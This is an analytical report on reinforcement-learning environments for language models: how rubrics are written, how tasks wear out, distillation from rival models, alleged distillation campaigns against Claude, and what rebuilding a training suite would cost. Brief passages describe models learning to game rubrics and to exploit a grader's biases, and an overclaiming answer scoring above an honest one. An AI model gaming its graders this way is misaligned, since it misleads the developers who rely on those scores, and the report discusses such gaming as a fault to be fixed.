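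Researchers have tried several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Chen and colleagues describe two systems. One adds negative criteria during training whenever the model finds a new way to game the rubric, and the other combines the rubric with a test that runs the model's code.

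### Can a model write the rubric?

Stealing rubrics is useful only if a capable model can't write equally good ones, and in *RubricBench*, models working from the instruction alone could not. Judges that wrote their own criteria were right in 47–60% of pairs, 22 to 28 percentage points lower than with human criteria. The best rubric-writing method recovered only 54% of the human criteria, and about 69% of the criteria it wrote matched none of them. Having GPT-4o-mini write 32 rubrics instead of four did not help. Giving Gemini 3 Flash just two randomly chosen human criteria per task raised its accuracy to 75%, so even a small part of an expert's rubric can be worth copying.

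The models often missed requirements that the instruction left unstated. One user asked for Java code that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric required the answer to say that covering all cases was unrealistic. The model's rubric instead required a particular software library, so the judge using it rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every case.

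Newer models did not clearly do better. The gap was about 27 points for GPT-4o-mini and 28 for GPT-5.1. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-5.4, which reached only 60% with its own criteria. Models released since may do better.

Sun and colleagues almost closed the gap with human criteria. They gave the open model gpt-oss-120b about 36,600 pairs of answers for which the better one was known, and asked which criterion would separate the two, rather than asking it to describe a good answer. They pooled the resulting criteria and trained a small network to choose which ones to use for each prompt. With six of these criteria per prompt, the judge was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% with human criteria. On safety questions it still did worse, at 83.8% compared with 92.5%. The test probably suited their method, because the training pairs came from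 one of the datasets used to build *RubricBench*, although they removed overlapping text. The method also depends on knowing which answers people prefer, and there is little public data on this for specialised office work.

Gunjal and colleagues' results showed that a good answer can supply similar information. In finance, models that write rubrics seem to lack facts more than ideas about what to check. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found that competing generators named most of the expert's criteria but did not give the correct values. For example, a criterion might require an answer to state a company's debt without giving the correct amount.

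Tkachenko and colleagues use answers from a strong and a weak model to improve a rubric. Their software writes five drafts of the rubric and keeps the one that best separates the two models. It then writes poor answers that might still score well, adds criteria for the faults it finds, and removes criteria that the weak model passes more often than the strong one. Two rounds raised the average correlation with experts' rankings of eight answers from 0.36 to 0.43, which is moderate but the best result among the methods they compared. They recommend that experts always review the rubrics. This advice suits Handshake, which sells expert work, but their figures support it.

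Reviewing rubrics takes experts less time than writing them from scratch, but it can still take many hours. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, models drafted the rubrics and six experts spent about 150 hours developing and correcting them. Experts may add less in creative writing. In *Writer-R1* (2026), answers revised with criteria from a 4-billion-parameter rubric generator scored as well as or better than answers revised with human-curated criteria.

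People paid to write rubrics may have chatbots write them instead. One retail specialist told 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) that she secretly used chatbots to help write difficult prompts after her time limit per task fell from eight hours to three and a half.

A stolen rubric is therefore worth least in fields with plenty of public reference answers or preference data, because a lab can generate its own there. It is worth more in specialised work, where it supplies facts and unstated requirements that a model would miss. Stolen rubrics could also help a lab write new ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote rubrics more like human experts' when it first saw expert rubrics for similar questions. If a suite also contains the experts' ideal answers, those may be worth more than the rubrics, since a model can use them to write rubrics that train models about as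 well as the physicians' own.

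## How long an environment stays useful

Even a reliable grader stops being useful for training once it gives every attempt at a task the same score, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If a model passes a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that a group of n attempts gives no signal is:

chance of no signal = pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that every attempt passes, and the second is the chance that every attempt fails. With a 70% pass rate and eight attempts, the sum is 0.7⁸ + 0.3⁸, or about 6%.

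| Pass rate | No signal, 8 attempts | No signal, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost never |
| 70% | 6% | almost never |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 85% | 27% |

Larger groups help when the pass rate is very low or very high, but a group of 64 attempts takes eight times as much computing as a group of eight. At a pass rate of 2%, about 27% of groups of 64 still contain no success.

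Practitioners told Barber and Denain that a task needs a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, and one gave about 70% as the point at which to retire it. The formula explains the lower limit, because below it every attempt fails in most groups unless the groups are very large. It does not explain the upper limit, since at a 70% pass rate about 94% of groups of eight still contain both passes and failures. A lab that retires a task at that point presumably expects the same amount of computing to teach the model more on a harder task.

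Training on exhausted tasks can also hold a model back slightly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The rewards provided no signal, so the main influence on the model was GRPO's penalty for drifting from its reference copy.

### How quickly tasks wear out

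*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of usefulness while training Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 problems from MATH, with eight attempts at each. The share of problems that the model solved on all eight attempts rose from almost zero to over 50% within 50 steps, then levelled off at about 75%, leaving roughly 3,000 useful problems. After 250 steps, the model failed all eight attempts on only about 5% of problems, so few hard problems remained.

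A task that a model solves eight times out of eight may still be useful for training, because a model with a 90% pass rate gets that result 43% of the time. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models only on problems the base model had solved eight times out of eight. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

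Measurements of hard tasks are unreliable too. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly listed the problems that a small model passed at most 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the lists overlapped by only 63–73%, and the researchers project that an overlap of 90% would take 242 attempts. The model later solved 116 of 218 problems at least once in 128 attempts, though a standard filter had removed all 218 because they earned no reward in training.

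Hard tasks can also become useful as the model improves. In *PRISM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model failed some coding problems in all 16 attempts before RL, but its pass rate on them rose steadily during training. A suite with a wide range of difficulty can therefore stay useful for a while after the model has mastered the easier tasks.

### Benchmark lifetimes

Labs do not publish how long their training tasks stay useful, so benchmark scores are the best public proxy. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. When it launched, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98%, although by then Epoch AI had corrected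 the benchmark and reduced it to 43 problems.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long tasks in a simulated desktop, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, lists a later result of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but that result used modified tasks and grading. The table uses ARC Prize's own results for the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and the GPT-6 Astra result is from the Standard harness.

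| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 0.5% (March 2026) | 30% (July 2026), 62.7% (September 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% (June 2026) | 41.7% (September 2026, modified) |

FrontierMath gives a rough estimate of how quickly an environment loses its usefulness. The odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose from 1/19 to 49 in 14 months, doubling about every six weeks. At that rate, a single task's pass rate would take about ten months to rise from 2% to 70%.

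A training task probably stops being useful sooner than a benchmark, because the model practises on it directly, while labs are not supposed to train on benchmarks. Most of the people in Mercor's project, for instance, could no longer find a leading agent's mistakes after six months. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier version of Tier 4. That access does not seem to explain the rise in scores, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of those OpenAI could access, though the difference was not statistically significant.

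An average score is also a poor guide to individual tasks. A model that scores 50% might pass every task half the time, which is ideal for training, or always pass half the tasks and never pass the rest, which is useless. Benchmark builders choose tasks that current models fail, so many would be too hard to train on when the benchmark launches. Once models pass most of the tasks, some of the remaining failures may come from flawed tests.

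### Getting more from worn tasks

The simplest remedy is to filter tasks by difficulty. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) describes methods that keep tasks within a band of pass rates or favour those near 50%. Some methods, such as DAPO, discard groups of attempts that give no training signal only after running them, which takes more computation as fewer tasks in a collection remain useful. In the later stages of Xu and colleagues' run, about 75% of problems were always solved and 5% never, so about a fifth gave a signal. At that rate, the software would have to run about 1,280 groups of eight attempts to fill a batch of 256 groups, and would use 2,048 of the 10,240 attempts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids much of this waste by predicting each task's difficulty before running any attempts.

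Filtering saves computing but does not make an exhausted task useful again. Yang and colleagues tried to make such tasks useful again by having the model write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group of eight. The two model sizes had average scores 6.4% and 9.0% higher than with ordinary GRPO. The wrong solutions seem to have supplied useful information, because adding only imaginary zeros to the group's rewards gave the larger model a lower average score than ordinary GRPO. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) instead starts the model partway through a wrong solution, so it has to recover from the mistake.

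Builders can also combine old tasks into harder ones. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the answer to the first problem is 7. The software replaces the number 1 in a second problem with Y and adds that Y is 6 less than the first answer, so the model has to solve both problems in order. Joining test problems this way reduced the share that one model always solved from 81.5% to 41.4%. In theory, 12,000 problems give almost 144 million ordered pairs. Training on 12,000 joined problems instead of the 12,000 originals raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 28.1% to 30.3%. The method requires a numerical answer that can feed into the next problem, so it would rarely work for a task like writing a legal memo.

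### Environments that adjust their difficulty

A generator can produce new problems indefinitely, but a model will still stop learning from them if their difficulty stays the same. Reasoning Gym is an early public collection of generated reasoning problems. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) lists it among projects that train on a fixed range of difficulty, and introduces 400 environments that adjust their difficulty to the model.

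Each of these environments has numbered difficulty levels. In a sorting task, for example, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at level zero. When the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the current top level, the software adds the next level, and it eventually drops the easiest levels. In the sorting environment, a fixed range of easy levels stopped producing useful problems once the model had mastered them. A fixed range that included very hard levels kept producing some, but far fewer than the range that adapted to the model.

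The researchers then used all 400 environments to train ProRL-1.5B-v2, an NVIDIA model that had stopped improving from training on about 136,000 problems. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while further training on those problems added only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours. The new environments also contained different kinds of problems, so adaptive difficulty does not explain the whole gain. But in a separate comparison on 256 environments, adaptive difficulty consistently did better than a fixed difficulty range.

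Even an endless supply of problems from one environment cannot replace a varied suite. Zeng and colleagues trained four models with the same setup on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, and each increase improved results on 50 environments that the models had not seen. This is better evidence for variety than most public experiments provide, although it covers only small models and reasoning puzzles. The team also tried having leading models write environments, but quality was hard to maintain, so people built all 400 environments.

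Models now do part of this work, as in *Envs-FORGE*. The difficulty of open-ended office tasks is less easy to adjust, because no single setting makes a negotiation harder the way a longer list makes sorting harder.

### Longer tasks

For office work, builders can make tasks longer. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a verified version of the original but completed 20.6% of the new tasks. Length itself seems to matter, since no model in one comparison completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

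But longer tasks are expensive to train on. Opus 4.8's best run cost about $72 per task, so a group of eight attempts would cost about $580 at that rate, though a lab would pay less to run its own model. If all eight failed under a pass-or-fail grader, the lab would get no training signal from them.

Partial credit reduces this risk. *OSWorld 2.0* checks an average of 27 points per task. The open model MiniMax M3 completed only 4.6% of the tasks but had an average partial score of 22.3%. Its attempts at a task could therefore receive different scores, and so provide a training signal, even if none of them finished the task.

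### Tasks the leader has outgrown

A task that no longer helps a leading lab may be at its most useful to a lab some months behind. Suppose the odds of passing a task double every month, somewhat faster than on FrontierMath because the models are training on similar tasks. A follower six months behind the leader then has odds 64 (2⁶) times lower. When the leader passes a task 98% of the time, its odds are 49. The follower's odds are 49/64, or about 0.77, which is a pass rate of 43%. The table shows how useful the same task is to each lab at different times, with eight attempts per group.

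| Leader's pass rate | No signal for leader | Follower's pass rate | No signal for follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.2% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 88% |
| 70% | 6% | 3.5% | 75% |
| 98% | 85% | 43% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 61% |

If the leader retires the task at 70%, a follower that copies it that day has a pass rate of 3.5%, just above the practitioners' minimum. The follower could then train on it for about six months, which is how far it trails the leader in this example, before reaching 70% itself. By the time the leader retires a task, it has probably also repaired many of the faults in the task's grader. A lab that protects its retired tasks less carefully than its current ones would therefore expose the files that are more immediately useful to a follower.

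The leader's newest tasks would be too hard for the follower at first. If the leader passes a task 10% of the time, the follower would need another three and a half months to pass it 2% of the time. With a larger gap between the labs, even retired tasks might be too hard. A follower twelve months behind would pass only about 1.2% of attempts at a task that the leader passes 98% of the time.

*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) shows a similar pattern in models of different sizes. In training, a 0.6-billion-parameter model failed every attempt in just over 60% of groups, and only about 34% of groups contained both passes and failures. For two larger models from the same family, 44–49% of groups were mixed, and a larger share of the useless groups contained only passes. The smallest model got the least from this collection, so easier tasks help a follower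 only if they are not still too hard for it.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, with one action per step, Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the tasks, Kimi 2.6 and MiniMax M3 each completed 4.6%, and Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 2.8%. Tasks like these would probably be almost too hard to be useful for the open models unless the grader gave partial credit. The original OSWorld is closer to the last row of the table. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that open models now also score over 80% on the original, while the best of them scores 55.1% on the paper's harder version.

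The leader's records would make a stolen suite more useful. If they include pass rates for the leader's earlier models, the follower could look for a model about as capable as its own and start with the tasks that suited that model. The pass rates would be only a rough guide, because they vary so much between measurements. A follower that copied adaptive environments would not need these records, because such environments start with easy problems and adjust the difficulty to suit any model. They would also stay useful longer than a fixed set of tasks.

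However, a follower that can buy access to the leader's model may not need to copy tasks the leader has outgrown, since that model could help it make substitutes. ChinaTalk argues that once a slide deck environment is old enough, a developer might as well have GPT-6 Astra make the example slides, or even the environment, instead of buying one from a vendor.

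## Training on a rival's outputs or on its environments

A follower can get some of what a leader's model learned in its environments by training on that model's output, without copying the environments. In this method, called distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher has already found good ways to solve the tasks, so the student can learn them without a grader and with far fewer attempts. But the follower needs access to the teacher and can learn only from what the teacher's owner lets customers see.

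### Imitating the teacher's text

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer has the teacher model answer a set of prompts, then fine-tunes the student on the answers. This works with any model that returns text. *DeepSeek-R1* compares this method with RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled version learned from 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had produced with R1, while the other version trained with RL for more than 10,000 steps.

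| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after RL | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation did much better on AIME 2024 than the best open replication on this base model, which reached 50%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective for smaller models, but that going beyond what people can do may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which a follower would not have to pay. DeepSeek trained R1 on its private questions, so anyone who trains on R1's answers also gets some benefit from those questions.

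A student model may need very few examples. *s1* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 samples distilled from Google's Gemini, and the result nearly matched Gemini 2.0 Thinking on AIME 2024. Part of its score came from a test-time technique that made the model continue reasoning when it was about to stop. The base model must also have had most of the mathematical ability already, since 1,000 examples could hardly have provided it.

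Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, later trained models on the same mathematics questions with either RL or distillation, and RL did better in almost every case. Distillation followed by RL did better than either alone, though they could test this only on models with up to three billion parameters. Their usual teacher had 14 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek's teacher, R1, has 671 billion, which may explain why distillation worked so much better for DeepSeek.

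Like Yue and colleagues, Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve, while RL did more for its success on a single attempt. This suggests that distillation could make a copied suite of environments more useful. If a follower's model passes a task 0.2% of the time, about 98% of its groups of eight attempts contain no success, so it learns nothing from them. If distillation first raised its pass rate to 5%, that share would fall to about 66%.

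### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student that only imitates sees the situations its teacher gets into, and not the ones that follow from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation corrects this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher score every token of it:

reward for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. The reward is zero if both models give the token the same probability. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but this method can penalise the step where the student went wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a student that does arithmetic on ice cubes in a frying pan and forgets that they melt. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin the mistaken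 reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which follows from the text before it.

On-policy distillation can save a lot of computing. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team showing that RL brought a small Qwen3 model to 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60%, and then used on-policy distillation to raise it to 70%. It estimates that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would have taken 9 times as much computing if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if they had to be generated. The company based this estimate on extrapolating to two million prompts, without running that training, and it sells the training service it used.

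In another experiment, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for the original run, and needed 50 to 100 times less computing. It could approximately match its teacher even by practising on a single mathematics problem, with 5,120 attempts in total. RL uses most of its computing to find a good strategy, and a student with the right teacher can skip that search. A follower with such a teacher would hardly need a suite of mathematics tasks.

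But the follower would need the teacher's probability for each token that the student wrote. It could get these from an open-weight model but not from a closed model that returns only text. Labs therefore mostly use their own models as teachers for on-policy distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how a lab usually trains separate specialists with RL, for example in mathematics, coding and agentic work, then distils them all into one model. The specialists are usually the same size as the student. NVIDIA used more than ten specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra. This approach still depends on the lab's environments, because the specialists gain the skills they pass on through RL in those environments.

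### Where students fall short

A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a stronger student model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that small models can struggle to learn from correct reasoning by much stronger ones. The paper measures this by giving the student the first part of a correct solution and checking how often the student can finish it. According to *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), small differences in style also add up over a long solution until the student reaches a point unlike anything in its training.

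On-policy distillation also has problems. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student. One came from the same training pipeline as the student, and the other was that teacher after further RL. The first helped little, while the second produced much larger gains and closed more of the gap between student and teacher. Most of what the student could usefully learn came from the teacher's further RL.

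Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They took a small model that RL had already improved and gave it a larger teacher that performed slightly better but had not had that RL. The student fell back to about its level before RL. A follower that has trained in good environments could therefore undo its own progress by distilling from the wrong teacher. Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's scores become less reliable later in a long attempt, and they doubt that the method in its current form suits long agentic tasks, which are the tasks labs now buy environments for.

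Student models can also pick up faults that reasoning benchmarks miss. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found stereotyping in 10.5% of distilled models' responses to harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. But the distilled models did better on privacy, and the study did not compare them with their teachers, so it cannot show which faults they inherited.

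### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Lab | Alleged exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading with rubrics, and replacements for politically sensitive answers |
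| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it attributed the accounts "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's alleged accounts to individual researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

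OpenAI made similar claims that month in a memo to a US House committee. In the memo, reported by Seetharaman and Arámburo for Reuters, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work. It also said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had hidden their origin by going through outside services. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News.

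Later allegations described larger campaigns. In a letter that became public in June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest campaign against it so far. By September it had named seven labs. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief summary of another outlet's report, puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges, about nine times the February total for all three labs. Also in September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation.

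Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back China's progress. The American companies do have an interest in the matter. Anthropic, for instance, uses the campaigns to argue for the export controls it already supported.

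### What outsiders could check

Nobody outside the companies has published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm the campaigns. IBTimes UK makes the same point about newer claims from anonymous sources that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. Similar answers from two models would not prove that one was trained on the other's outputs either. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a September advisory, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI.

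The best independent evidence comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other records and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages.

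These documents confirm that the practice is common and that some of it is described openly in academic papers. They do not confirm the alleged use of fraudulent accounts or show how much the leading Chinese models gained. Chinese industry sources told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also explain the models' progress. In a memo described by ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a narrower claim than the accusations might suggest, warning that distillers could release much cheaper products that seem to match American ones on certain benchmarks.

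### Choosing between the two routes

| | Distillation from a closed model | Training in copied environments |
|---|---|---|
| What the follower needs | Access to the teacher, directly or through a reseller | The files, sandboxes and working RL software |
| Main use of computing | Fine-tuning on finished answers | Making and grading many attempts at each task |
| Earliest start | When the teacher is available to customers | When the follower gets the files |
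| Main limits | Hidden reasoning, detection and the teacher's ability | Task difficulty, faulty graders and the follower's base model |

Distilling a rival's outputs takes less time than training in its environments, because the distiller can skip nearly all of the rollouts. ChinaTalk cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70% of the time in RL post-training. ChinaTalk adds that a lab training on slide decks made by a leading model also benefits from the environments where that model learned to make them.

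Hidden reasoning makes it harder to train on a rival's outputs. DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning to train its students on, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return only a summary of the reasoning and the final answer. Hiding the reasoning protects agentic skills less well, because the customer's own software carries out the model's commands and edits and can record them. That may be why so many of the requests Anthropic describes concerned coding and tool use. Hiding or altering the reasoning may also protect less than it seems to. Javaheri and colleagues argue that labs have tested their defences only on students fresh from distillation, and that some of these defences fail once the student also goes through RL. Honest customers may also notice heavier alterations to the text, since *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that one well-known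 method could make a model switch languages in the middle of its reasoning.

Distillers risk detection for as long as they are collecting outputs, while someone who copies files no longer faces that risk once the copying is done. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90–99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. But the reporting on GPT-6 Astra suggests that the Chinese labs then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were reportedly looser. If so, one lab's safeguards protect its own model but do little to stop distillation as long as a comparable model is easier to access.

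In the long run, the most important limit on imitation is the teacher's ability. Imitation does not train a student to do better than the answers it copies, whereas a test suite rewards a correct repair even if no existing model could have written it. This is the main argument that environments can let a follower overtake the leader. It is sound in principle, but none of these experiments shows that happening. ChinaTalk argues that RL determines a model's final capability, because the last half of the improvement is much harder than the first. It also admits that the evidence conflicts, since Mistral Large 4 gained more from RL while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 apparently gained more from fine-tuning.

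A follower that stole a leader's environments could also start training earlier than one that distilled the leader's outputs, because the leader's current tasks are for a model it has not yet released. Many of those tasks would be too hard for the follower's model at first, however.

### Using a rival's model as judge or author

A follower can combine the two routes by having the rival's model grade its own model's attempts instead of supplying answers. Just Security describes DeepSeek's alleged rubric requests as using Claude as a reward model for RL. The follower's model could then learn to write better answers than the rival's model, since recognising good work is often easier than producing it. It could also learn to exploit the rival model's biases as a grader.

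This takes many requests. Even if DeepSeek had used each of its alleged 150,000 exchanges to grade one attempt, it would have graded less than 3% of the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training run. But the exchanges might have been enough to test some rubrics or to produce examples for training its own judge.

A rival's model can also write the tasks. Anthropic says distillers sometimes want tens of thousands of unique tasks for RL rather than answers to imitate. Tasks have an advantage over a borrowed judge because the follower keeps them after losing access to the rival's model and can use them to train each new model of its own. If the tasks come with tests, the student model can also find solutions that the rival's model did not. But the rival's model still has to write correct tests, which is hardest for tasks at the limit of its ability.

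Copied environments would make distillation more effective. Their graders could reject the teacher's wrong answers before the student learned from them. Their prompts might also help. Li and colleagues found that on-policy distillation worked better with prompts from the teacher's own post-training data, although they had to mix in other prompts to keep the student's answers varied. A stolen suite would contain such prompts for the leader's model, but the follower could use them only for ordinary distillation from text. Nobody seems to have tested whether they help there.

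A leading model's outputs can also reach a lagging lab through a vendor. Mercor had models help fill in the documents for its legal environment, and at least one contractor elsewhere has admitted to secretly using chatbots to write prompts. A lab that buys tasks made this way trains partly on the outputs of another company's model, perhaps without knowing it. The model's developer would find this hard to detect, because it would see only requests from the vendor or contractor, who may look like any other customer.

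## What it would cost to rebuild a frontier lab's suite

A follower that neither copies a leader's environments nor trains on its outputs can pay to build its own suite. At 2026 prices this might cost about $200 million, though plausible assumptions give a range of $26 million to $1.1 billion. Building the suite would also take months, so stealing one would save time as well as money.

### What environments and tasks sell for

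The two Chinese prices in the table date from November 2026 and come from 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on data companies.

| Item | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain; ChinaTalk |
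| One contract | Often six to seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Record of a user's actions, in China | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($150–$440) | 虎嗅网 |
| Record of a complete work process, in China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | 虎嗅网 |

Several interviewees agreed on the range for tasks, but only one gave the $300,000 figure. The $20,000 tasks are especially complex software engineering problems. The Chinese prices fall mostly within the same range, although a record of someone's work is a different product from a task with a grader.

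Vendors base their prices on an expert's usual pay and the hours a task takes, according to 虎嗅网. They may also charge for writing the scoring criteria, building the environment and finding errors. Some tasks have more than 100 criteria, which raises the price. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, so about $1,300 of a $2,000 task would be expert pay. A lab that hired the same experts directly could save at most a third, but would have to manage them itself.

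The price also depends on whether the vendor can sell the same files again. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes data as nonrival, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others, and identifies five ways of pricing it, ranging from licences per unit to commissioned work. A commission has to cover the whole cost of production, but an extra copy of a finished product costs the vendor almost nothing. Inc. Russia reports gross margins of 80–90% on data that Micro1 can sell to several customers, compared with the 33% that 茄子 gives for Mercor's whole business in the second quarter. The loss of resale income probably explains the premium for exclusive rights. A vendor that could sell the same tasks to four or five labs would want about four or five times the price to sell them to only one.

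### Three cases

A simple formula for the cost of rebuilding a suite is:

cost = environments × unit cost + tasks × unit cost × (1 + share reworked) + staff and quality control

DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on about 85,000 prompts, a public reference point for the number of tasks. That many would cost $17 million at $200 each or $170 million at $2,000 each. DeepSeek generated the tasks itself, so it probably paid much less.

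Training on 85,000 tasks could cost more than buying them. Erdil and colleagues expected an attempt to use about 500,000 tokens by August 2026, and they priced tokens at $15 per million, the retail price of xAI's Grok 4. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs $480 per task. They assumed that a lab would use each task in five runs, which brings the cost to $2,400 per task, or $204 million in total. But they took the 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek's revised paper gives 16 for R1-Zero. With 16 attempts, the cost falls to $600 per task, or $51 million in total. A lab that runs its own model would also pay less than the retail price.

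A frontier lab's suite is probably larger and more varied than DeepSeek's. No lab has published the size of its collection, so the quantities in the table are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website copies at $20,000 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Complex applications at $300,000 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Tasks | 50,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Average price per task | $200 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
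| Share of tasks reworked | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Staff for one year at $500,000 each | 20 | 100 | 300 |
| **Cost of environments** | $5 million | $21 million | $80 million |
| **Cost of tasks** | $11 million | $130 million | $900 million |
| **Cost of staff** | $10 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| **Total** | **$26 million** | **$201 million** | **$1.13 billion** |

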